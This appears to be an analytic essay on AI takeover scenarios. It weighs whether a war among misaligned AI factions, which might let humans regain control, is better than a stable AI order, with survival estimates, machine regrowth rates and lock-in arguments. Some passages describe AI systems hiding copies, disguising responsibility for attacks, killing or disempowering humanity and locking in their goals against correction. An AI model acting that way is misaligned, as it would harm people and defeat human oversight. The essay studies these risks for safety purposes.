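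### Could enough people survive?

In *What is the likelihood that civilizational collapse would directly lead to human extinction*, the researcher Luisa Rodriguez considers catastrophes that don't involve AI and that kill 50, 90 or 99.99 percent of people. The worst would leave about 800,000 survivors, with heavily damaged infrastructure and a temporarily colder climate. She thinks extinction within a generation would be fairly unlikely even then. Her best guess is that extinction becomes more likely than not when the number of survivors falls below a threshold somewhere between 80,000 and 8,000.

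Part of her reasoning is that survivors would live in scattered groups, and only one large enough group has to last. Suppose 8 million survivors live in 800 groups of 10,000, and each group has a 99 percent chance of dying out. If their fates are independent, the chance that all of them die out is

0.99⁸⁰⁰ ≈ 0.0003,

or about one in 3,000. With 80 groups of 100,000 and the same chance for each, it would be 45 percent, although Rodriguez doubts that such large groups would be so likely to fail.

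Survivors could also live on leftover food and goods for a while. She calls this the grace period, and in her mildest case it lasts one to ten years. Survivors would need that time to learn how to feed themselves. She describes well-equipped European explorers who starved where local people lived comfortably, such as the more than 100 men of the Franklin expedition in the Arctic. But one to two billion people are subsistence farmers who already know how to grow their own food.

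One reader thought she was too pessimistic about food, because survivors could eat the world's billion cattle and even simple farming with modern knowledge produces far more than hunting and gathering. Another reader was more worried, arguing that if fear of disease kept people from cooperating in groups larger than about 100, they might have to hunt and gather, and could wipe out the animals and plants they relied on. That reader also mentioned a claim that, without artificial fertilizer and pesticides, modern crop varieties do worse than traditional ones.

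Rodriguez's calculation works for dangers that strike some groups and miss others, such as droughts and local diseases, but not for a rebuilding AI, which could threaten every group at once. If the AI had a 50 percent chance of returning and killing everyone, the chance of extinction would be at least 50 percent however many groups there were. She sets aside the possibility of a second catastrophe, which may be the main danger after an AI war.

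The weapons could also be worse than any she considers. Shulman (2020), in *Comment on "Nuclear war is unlikely to cause human extinction"*, agrees that today's nuclear arsenals are very unlikely to kill everyone directly. But he warns that much larger future arsenals might do so if used together with engineered diseases and drones that could reach people in bunkers. *Could slaughterbots wipe out humanity?* concludes that drone swarms probably wouldn't threaten humanity's existence by themselves, though they could help cause a collapse in a world war. After an exhausting war, drones would stop working once nobody recharged or repaired them, but diseases could keep spreading.

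### How fast the machines come back

If a war leaves a fraction *f* of machine capacity, and that capacity doubles every *T* years, it returns to its old level after

*T* × log₂(1/*f*)

years. A thousandfold loss takes about ten doublings to repair. That is five years if capacity doubles every six months and ten if it doubles every year. If the war left only a millionth instead of a thousandth, people would gain just another five or ten years.

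People may have less time to act, because the machines could become too strong to stop long before they fully regrew. The table's last column assumes that people can defeat the machines only while machine capacity is below a hundredth of its old level.

| Capacity doubles every | From a thousandth to full capacity | From a thousandth to a hundredth |
|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 5 years | 1.7 years |
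| Year | 10 years | 3.3 years |
| 20 months | 17 years | 5.5 years |
| 2 years | 20 years | 6.6 years |

Some evidence suggests that these doubling times are realistic. In *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, Binder (2026) uses US government data on what 402 industries buy from each other to estimate how fast a fully automated economy could grow. With 2017 production methods, such an economy could double its output about once a year, or in well under two years if we include construction time. If it reinvested only half its output, it would double every 20 months. Binder assumes no new technology and expects the true rate to be higher.

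A shattered economy would probably grow more slowly at first. Binder's fastest growth requires machines, materials and energy in the right proportions, but a war might leave plenty of trucks and no working chip factory. In Binder's model of the transition from today's economy, which has few robots, electricity generation takes about four years to double and another two to double again. If a damaged machine economy needed four years for its first doubling, two for its second and one for each after that, it would repair a thousandfold loss in about 14 years. It could also recycle metal from the ruins instead of mining more.

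### How fast people rebuild

Societies have recovered from disasters at very different speeds. A Happier World, a video channel about humanity's long-term future, notes that Hiroshima had limited train service and working water pumps within days of the atomic bombing, and regained its population within a decade. Europe's population took two centuries to recover from the Black Death, and Rome's didn't pass its ancient peak until the 1930s. Hiroshima could get help from the rest of Japan, but after an AI war there might be no undamaged country to help.

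Existential Crunch's *How long until recovery after collapse?* estimates that reaching a modern economy would take about 5,000 years from hunting and gathering, with a range of 3,400 to 8,500, and about 500 years from a pre-industrial society. The 500-year estimate is based on how long rich countries took to move most of their workers out of farming. China cut the share of its workers in farming from about 80 to 25 percent in only 50 years, but it could borrow technology from countries that had already industrialized.

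Survivors might recover faster than these estimates suggest, because they would have books, tools and people who remembered how things worked. But they would have less coal within easy reach. A Happier World argues that 80 million survivors, 1 percent of humanity, would probably industrialize again, but that doing so without such coal would be extremely hard. A reader of Existential Crunch replied that some deposits are still easy to reach, and that cities and landfills contain more accessible metal than ever.

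If the machines need ten years to recover, even a 50-year human recovery is far too slow. People would therefore have to find and destroy the machines within those ten years instead of rebuilding first, while also trying to feed themselves.

### Keeping the machines down

People could destroy a small robot factory without a modern economy, but they would have to destroy machines faster than the machines could multiply. If the machines' capacity doubles every six months, people have to destroy about 11 percent of it each month to keep it level. If it doubles every year, they have to destroy about 6 percent. Even if they destroyed 20 percent a month of a capacity that doubles every six months, they would need more than five years to reduce it by another factor of a thousand.

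A hidden copy of an AI would be harder to find than a factory. If there were 100 such copies and people had a 99 percent chance of finding each one, they would have only a 37 percent chance of finding them all. But a copy on a disk can't do anything without a computer and power to run it. People might therefore be safer guarding the remaining chip factories and large computers than trying to find every disk.

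Survivors would also have to resist using the machines themselves. A reader of Rodriguez's study observed that groups can fight out of fear of each other, even when all would prefer peace. After an AI war, a community afraid of its neighbors might restart a data center for protection. Another reader worried that survivors could regain access to powerful weapons before restoring law and order, so a partial collapse might be more dangerous than a complete one.

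Haydn Belfield, who wrote the chapter on collapse and recovery in *How Worlds Collapse*, thinks a collapse is unlikely to lead to extinction or to be permanent, but that we can't rule out either. In a comment on the script by A Happier World, he says it matters more which ethical and political systems dominate the recovered world, since they might be much worse than today's. After an AI war, keeping machines suppressed might require a government that could search every building and control every computer, and such a government might be hard to remove once the danger had passed.

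### When a third party is waiting

In 602, a usurper killed the Byzantine emperor Maurice, and the Sasanian king of Persia, Khosrow II, used the murder as a reason to attack. His armies took Syria, Palestine and Egypt. In 626, a Persian army stood across the water from Constantinople while its Avar allies besieged the city. The emperor Heraclius struck back through the Caucasus with Turkic allies and won a battle near Nineveh in December 627. Persian nobles overthrew Khosrow two months later, and the two empires made peace on roughly their old borders.

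Neither empire had long to recover. Persia went through many rulers in the next four years while plague spread through part of the empire. Arab armies then invaded both empires, defeating the Byzantines at the Yarmuk River in 636 and taking the Persian capital soon afterward. The last Sasanian king died in 651. The Byzantines lost Syria and Egypt but kept Constantinople for another eight centuries, apart from a period under crusader rule.

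The war between Byzantium and Persia didn't devastate the Arabs, since most of the fighting took place far from Mecca and Medina. By 633, Muhammad and his successor Abu Bakr had united most of Arabia, and many Arabs had fought for or against the two empires. Historians disagree about how much the earlier war explains the Arab conquests, since the Arab armies also had capable commanders and a shared faith.

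People in an AI war would be more like the farmers of Syria and Egypt, who got new rulers instead of independence after the empires fought over their land. The closest equivalent to the Arabs would be a faction that had stayed out of the fighting or kept an intact base. Such a faction is more likely to remain if there are more factions to begin with. If each has an independent 80 percent chance of ruin, the chance that all of them are ruined is 64 percent with two factions and 33 percent with five.

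### Would the factions stop first?

AI factions that foresaw people regaining control would have a strong reason to stop fighting. Suppose two equal factions expect that fighting on would give each a 45 percent chance of controlling everything, and people a 10 percent chance. Both would accept any split of control that gave each at least 45 percent. If people's chance rose to 40 percent, each faction would expect only 30 percent from fighting on, so both would accept a wider range of splits. The closer people came to regaining control, the more the factions would gain by making peace. They could also remove the threat by killing people and then continue their war.

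Fighting also shows each side how strong the other is, which removes one obstacle to a deal. But a truce between two ruined factions would be hard to keep. Suppose factions A and B were each down to a thousandth of their old capacity, and A's capacity would double every six months and B's every seven. After five years of peace, A would be about 2.7 times as strong as B and would have a 73 percent chance of winning a new war. B would therefore have reason to keep fighting while its chance was still 50 percent. The damage from more fighting might not deter B, because five years of rebuilding would hardly reduce what it could eventually own.

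The factions might also ruin each other before they had a chance to stop. If both launched most of their weapons in the first hour, each might learn of the other's losses too late to stop. An AI that had committed in advance to retaliate might keep fighting even after it knew. Exhaustion therefore seems more likely to result from a short, very destructive exchange than from years of fighting that both sides could end at any time.

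### Could a failed war serve as a warning?

A smaller war might come early, while governments could still shut AI systems down. Two systems might wreck some of each other's data centers, kill thousands of people and leave human armies intact. This could persuade people to stop building such systems, though Redwood Research points out that failed bids for power could themselves kill many people.

The value of a failed takeover attempt would depend on what people did next. Suppose each attempt by AI systems to take over has a 30 percent chance of success. If people stopped building dangerous systems after the first failure, the total risk would stay at 30 percent. If they kept building them after each failure and faced up to three attempts, the total risk would be about 66 percent. It could be higher if later systems learned from the earlier attempts.

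People might also learn the wrong lesson. Governments could blame a rival state for the attack, especially if the AI systems had disguised who was responsible. Governments could also decide that they needed stronger AI systems for protection. Similarly, Stalin set up a special committee to speed up the Soviet atomic bomb program within weeks of the bombing of Hiroshima, and the Soviet Union tested its first bomb four years later.

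## Should humanity prefer a risky conflict to a stable AI order?

A war among AI systems is more likely than a stable order to kill everyone, but it might also leave the systems weak enough for people to regain control. In a stable order, such as a merger of the systems or a firm division of the world between them, people would most likely survive without any say over their future, and that would be unlikely to change. The choice depends on how much extra risk of extinction is worth accepting for a better chance of regaining control.

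### The rule

Let *X* be the value of extinction, *D* the value of disempowerment and *R* the value of recovery. If a situation has a chance *e* of extinction and a chance *r* of recovery, and disempowerment accounts for the rest, its average value is

*D* + *r*(*R* − *D*) − *e*(*D* − *X*).

Let Δ*r* be the chance of recovery that conflict adds, compared with a stable order, and Δ*e* the chance of extinction that it adds. Conflict is better only if

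Δ*r*(*R* − *D*) > Δ*e*(*D* − *X*).

The 25 percent in this example matches Greenblatt's estimate for takeovers in general, but the table as a whole is invented.

| | Extinction | Disempowerment | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conflict | 50% | 45% | 5% |
| Stable order | 25% | 74.5% | 0.5% |

Conflict raises the probability of recovery by 4.5 percentage points and the probability of extinction by 25. Let *X*, *R* and *D* be the values of extinction, recovery and disempowerment. If we set *X* to 0 and *R* to 1, conflict is better only if 0.045(1 − *D*) is more than 0.25*D*, so *D* has to be below about 0.15. Someone who puts *D* at 0.15 would be just as happy with certain disempowerment as with a gamble that offers a 15 percent chance of recovery and an 85 percent chance of extinction.

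The next table changes one number at a time.

| Change to the example | Conflict is better if *D* is below |
|---|---|
| None | 0.15 |
| Recovery after conflict is 1% | 0.02 |
| Recovery after conflict is 25% | 0.49 |
| Extinction in conflict is 30% | 0.47 |
| Extinction in conflict is 90% | 0.06 |
| Extinction under the order is 5% | 0.09 |
| Extinction under the order is 45% | 0.47 |

If conflict were less likely than the order to kill everyone and still offered the better chance of recovery, it would be better at any *D* between 0 and 1. The chance of recovery after conflict is probably the hardest of the probabilities to estimate, since 1 percent and 25 percent are both defensible. But *D* matters even more, because reasonable people could put it almost anywhere between 0 and 1, and some would put it below 0.

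### Red or dead

People argued about a similar choice during the Cold War, under the slogans "better red than dead" and "better dead than red". McMahan (1986), in *Nuclear Deterrence and Future Generations*, compared keeping American nuclear weapons, which risked nuclear war, with giving them up, which risked Soviet domination. He argued that we should reduce the chance of the much worse outcome even if this makes the less bad one more likely, provided the increase isn't significantly larger than the reduction and there are no other serious drawbacks. In the example, choosing the order over conflict lowers the chance of extinction by 25 percentage points and raises the chance of disempowerment by 29.5, so McMahan's principle probably favors the order. But the principle applies only if extinction is much worse than disempowerment.

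The philosopher Gregory Kavka, whom McMahan quotes and disputes, had a different principle for cases where we can rank the probabilities and the outcomes but can't put reliable numbers on them. He thought we should choose whatever gives us the best chance of avoiding disaster, and he used this principle to defend nuclear deterrence. If extinction and disempowerment both count as disasters, his principle favors conflict in our example, because the chance of disaster is 95 percent under conflict and 99.5 percent under the order.

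Kavka's principle seems much less attractive here than in the Cold War. Kavka thought deterrence would probably avoid both disasters, whereas an AI war would probably lead to one of them. It is hard to see why an extra 4.5 percent chance of avoiding both should decide the question regardless of how many more people die.

### What is survival without control worth?

**Priority for people now alive.** In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the philosopher Bostrom (2026) considers the life expectancy of people alive today. He assumes they would live an average of 40 more years without superintelligence and about 1,400 with a successful one, because it could cure aging. Under these assumptions, launching superintelligence immediately would increase their life expectancy even if it had a 97 percent chance of killing everyone at once. Bostrom sets aside future generations and asks when to build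 superintelligence, but we can apply the same measure to the choice between a risky conflict and a stable AI order.

If people would live 40 more years on average either under the AI order or after a recovery, *D* equals *R* and conflict has no advantage for them. They can expect 20 years with conflict and 30 with the order. The rule also leaves out deaths short of extinction, which matter a lot on this view. If the war killed 40 percent of people in the cases where humanity survived, the 20 years would fall to 12.

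The answer changes if recovery would give people the 1,400 years and AI rule would give them only 40. Then *D* is about 0.03, and conflict is better. This scenario doesn't seem very likely, because survivors of an exhausting war would have trouble growing food, let alone curing aging. An AI that cared about people could also offer such medicine to those it ruled. So this position usually favors the order, though the result depends on who would get the medicine.

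**Priority for the long-run future.** McMahan thought that ensuring future generations exist was of the utmost importance, and considerably more important than sparing them Soviet domination. If we think about disempowerment the same way, *D* is high. But people under Soviet rule could still hope that their descendants would be free and settle the stars. Under a stable AI order, people might keep one planet while the AI systems took everything else.

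Someone who cares about how the whole universe gets used would therefore see little difference between disempowerment and extinction. Redwood Research expects the long-run future to be much worse after a takeover even if humans survive. If people kept a billionth of the resources they might otherwise have had, and value were proportional to resources, *D* would be about a billionth. That is far below 0.15, so this person would prefer conflict in the example.

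That result depends on the assumption that an AI civilization would be worth nothing. *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), by Forethought, a research group that studies how to improve the long-run future, points out that AI systems would probably go on building a civilization after disempowering or killing humanity. We can call a takeover bad in the long run only if we judge that civilization to be worse than ours, as Forethought suspects most readers would.

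But a merged bloc might build a better civilization than a victor would, because it would have to satisfy several sets of values. Suppose that AI civilization is worth 0.1 under a merger and 0.02 under a victor, whether or not humans survive. Conflict is then worth 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.02, or about 0.07, while the order is worth 0.005 + 0.995 × 0.1, or about 0.10. A small difference in value between the two civilizations therefore outweighs the extra chance of recovery under conflict.

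Extinction may not be worth exactly 0 either. If humans died out but most other mammals survived, Forethought thinks it more than 50 percent likely that another species would eventually rebuild civilization. If all life on Earth ended, it puts the chance that aliens would someday settle our part of the universe at around 50 percent. *X* could therefore be higher than *D* if a war destroyed the machines along with humanity. But if any AI faction survived, it would probably not leave room for a successor.

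**Preventing extreme suffering.** Some outcomes could be worse than extinction. Redwood Research describes one way this could happen, in which an AI harms people to carry out a threat, either for itself or because another system pays it to. Let *S* be the value of such an outcome, and let Δ*s* be the chance of it that conflict adds. Conflict is now better only if

Δ*r*(*R* − *D*) > Δ*e*(*D* − *X*) + Δ*s*(*D* − *S*).

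Suppose that *S* is −10, so avoiding extreme suffering matters ten times as much as turning extinction into recovery. We can subtract the probability of extreme suffering from the chance of disempowerment and leave the rest of the example unchanged. If conflict has a 3 percent chance of leading to extreme suffering and the order has a 1 percent chance, the order is better for any *D* between 0 and 1. If we swap those two chances, conflict is better whenever *D* is below about 0.89. A two-point difference in the chance of extreme suffering can therefore matter more than a 25-point difference in the chance of extinction. Someone who cared only about preventing extreme suffering could ignore the other terms.

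It isn't clear whether Δ*s* is positive or negative. War gives factions more reason to make threats, and to carry them out when their commitments clash. But a war ends, while a stable order that mistreated people might keep doing so for as long as it lasted. A pact is also more likely to include a system that wants to harm people than a single victor is to be one, though the pact's other members might restrain it.

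If ordinary life under the AI systems would be worse than death, *D* is below 0. Under the rule, the extra risk of extinction then favors conflict. Anyone who reaches that conclusion should be very sure about *D*, because extinction can't be undone.

**Self-government above survival.** People who think life under AI rule has little worth would put *D* near 0 and prefer conflict. McMahan has a good reply to the Cold War version of this view. Soviet domination would have left people free to choose death, but nuclear war would also have killed those who wanted to live. He also thought that most people would find life under Soviet rule worth living, as most people already living under it did.

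The reply doesn't fully apply here, since an AI that wanted to preserve people might not let them die. But it shows that respect for liberty isn't a simple argument for risking everyone's life. McMahan adds that a person may be willing to die for their country only because others will live on. We can't infer from that willingness that everyone should be willing to risk the death of all.

A recovered society may also be less free than we assume when we set *R* at 1. The historian Michael Howard, whom McMahan cites, expected any government that emerged from a nuclear war to be authoritarian. If people could suppress the machines only by living under such a government, and we set *R* at 0.5, conflict would be better in the example only if *D* were below about 0.08.

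Someone unsure which of these positions is right can average their values for *D*, because the rule is linear. If they thought 0.05 and 0.6 equally plausible, the average would be about 0.33, which favors the order. This assumes the positions can share one scale for *X* and *R*, which many philosophers would dispute.

### Why an AI order might last

All of this assumes that people have little chance of recovery once the order is in place. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman (2023), in *AGI and Lock-in*, give the most detailed argument for this. They count a feature of the future as locked in when it is quite uncertain beforehand and much less uncertain afterward, as with human extinction. They argue that AGI would let an institution pursue almost any set of goals for millions, and plausibly trillions, of years.

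The institution would first have to preserve its goals. It could store them in digital files, which can be copied without errors. With enough copies in different places, only a worldwide catastrophe or a deliberate attack could destroy them all. The institution would also have to keep its AI systems loyal to those goals as they learned. For difficult decisions, it could restart an unchanged early version of a system and ask it what to do. It could also test systems in simulated crises, reset them often, and have many copies vote so that random changes canceled out.

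Finally, the institution would have to stop anyone from overthrowing it. Finnveden and colleagues list four things that have brought down governments in the past: foreign powers, the aging and death of leaders, new technology that favors new values, and rebellion. A merged AI bloc would have no foreign rivals, wouldn't age, and might eventually have invented everything there is to invent. Its soldiers would be loyal AI systems, and it could assign one of them to watch every human. (Aging may have mattered less than we'd expect. They mention an analysis in which the average dictator would rule only four years longer without it.)

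The order wouldn't need all of this from the start. Forethought gives the example of a government that is secure for only ten years but uses them to secure the next 20, then uses those to secure the next 40. So people could lose their last chance to change the order well before it was fully stable.

Several powers could also lock in their arrangements. Forethought points out that if star systems are much easier to defend than to attack, whoever holds them first could keep them indefinitely. A negotiated division could therefore last as long as a merger, and people who got no share at the start would probably never get one.

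Lock-in is less certain than this may make it sound. In *Weak point in “most important century”*, on Cold Takes, Holden Karnofsky called it one of the weakest points in his argument for the importance of this century. He described his treatment of it as hand-wavy, and he linked to informal notes by the physicist Jess Riedel, who later co-wrote *AGI and Lock-in* with Lukas Finnveden. *AGI and Lock-in* is much more thorough, but it mainly covers what is feasible, not what is likely. Finnveden and colleagues are less sure that an institution could rule out every change in its systems' values than that it could store those values.

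They also assume that the institution knows how to give AI systems the goals it wants. If a misaligned AI couldn't control its successors, its order might drift or split. That wouldn't necessarily help people, since the systems that replaced it would probably be just as powerful and might care about people less.

If the order treats people well, lock-in protects them. In an unstable world, even a small yearly risk of extinction would add up. An order permanently committed to keeping people alive could remove nearly all of that risk, including the risk of another AI war. The danger it posed to human survival would come mostly at the beginning, when the AI systems decided whether to spare people. Stability therefore makes *D* more valuable to anyone who wants humanity to last, even though it also makes recovery unlikely.

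### Does conflict keep options open?

One reason to prefer conflict is that competition has often brought change. Forethought lists the loss of competition as one thing that could fix the future in place. People might still influence the result as long as no faction has won.

In the example, people who survive the conflict have a one in ten chance of recovery, compared with one in 150 for people who survive under the order. But only half of the conflicts leave any survivors, and even those survivors may have lost the knowledge and equipment they would need to recover. And if one faction wins the war, it can lock in its rule just as a merged bloc could.

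War could even hasten lock-in. Forethought reports that sending small spacecraft to every star system in our galaxy, and to the other galaxies within reach, would probably take only minutes or hours of the Sun's total energy output. Warring factions that could capture enough of that energy would have a strong reason to launch before their rivals did. Finnveden and colleagues describe independent groups sending colonists in different directions as a possible lock-in event, because the groups might never be able to coordinate again.

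If the factions then destroyed each other on Earth, people might recover the planet but not the galaxies. To someone who cares mainly about long-run resources, this would be hardly better than disempowerment, so *R* − *D* would be close to 0 and the case for conflict would disappear. Conflict therefore seems to preserve humanity's options only if it happens before the factions can expand into space and ends without a winner. A long standoff could also preserve those options, and while it lasted it would kill far fewer people than a war.

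### Does the answer matter now?

War among misaligned AI systems and a stable order among them would both follow from the same failure to build AI systems that share our goals or stay under our control, and the best response to either is to prevent that failure. So which outcome is worse may matter little to most people's decisions. Redwood Research thinks the same about the chance of extinction after an AI takeover.

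The comparison could still affect whether we want many AI developers or few. In Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein's model, having more developers shortens the lag between the leader and its rivals, which makes several AI powers more likely to survive. Their safety recommendations all aim for several powers, and they tell readers who think a single power is safer to reverse every recommendation.

A rough calculation suggests how much this matters. Suppose a takeover is 20 percent likely, avoiding one is worth 1, and *D* is 0.5. In the example, the order is then worth about 0.38 and conflict about 0.28. A policy that shifted ten percentage points of probability from conflict to the order after a takeover would gain 0.2 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.002. Lowering the chance of takeover from 20 to 19.7 percent would gain about as much. If *D* were 0.9, the policy would be worth about as much as lowering the chance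 of takeover to 19 percent.

So the number of developers probably matters more through its effect on the chance of a takeover. Competition among many developers could make them cut corners, while having only a few could give too much power to whoever controls them. This number also doesn't determine whether their AI systems fight, since systems from ten companies could form a cartel and systems from two could go to war.

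How developers train AI systems to treat each other may be more directly relevant. Teaching them to negotiate and keep agreements would make war less likely, but might help them act together against people. Someone who puts *D* at 0.9 has more reason to accept that tradeoff than someone who puts it near 0. But if the training made a takeover even slightly more likely, both might have reason to reject it.
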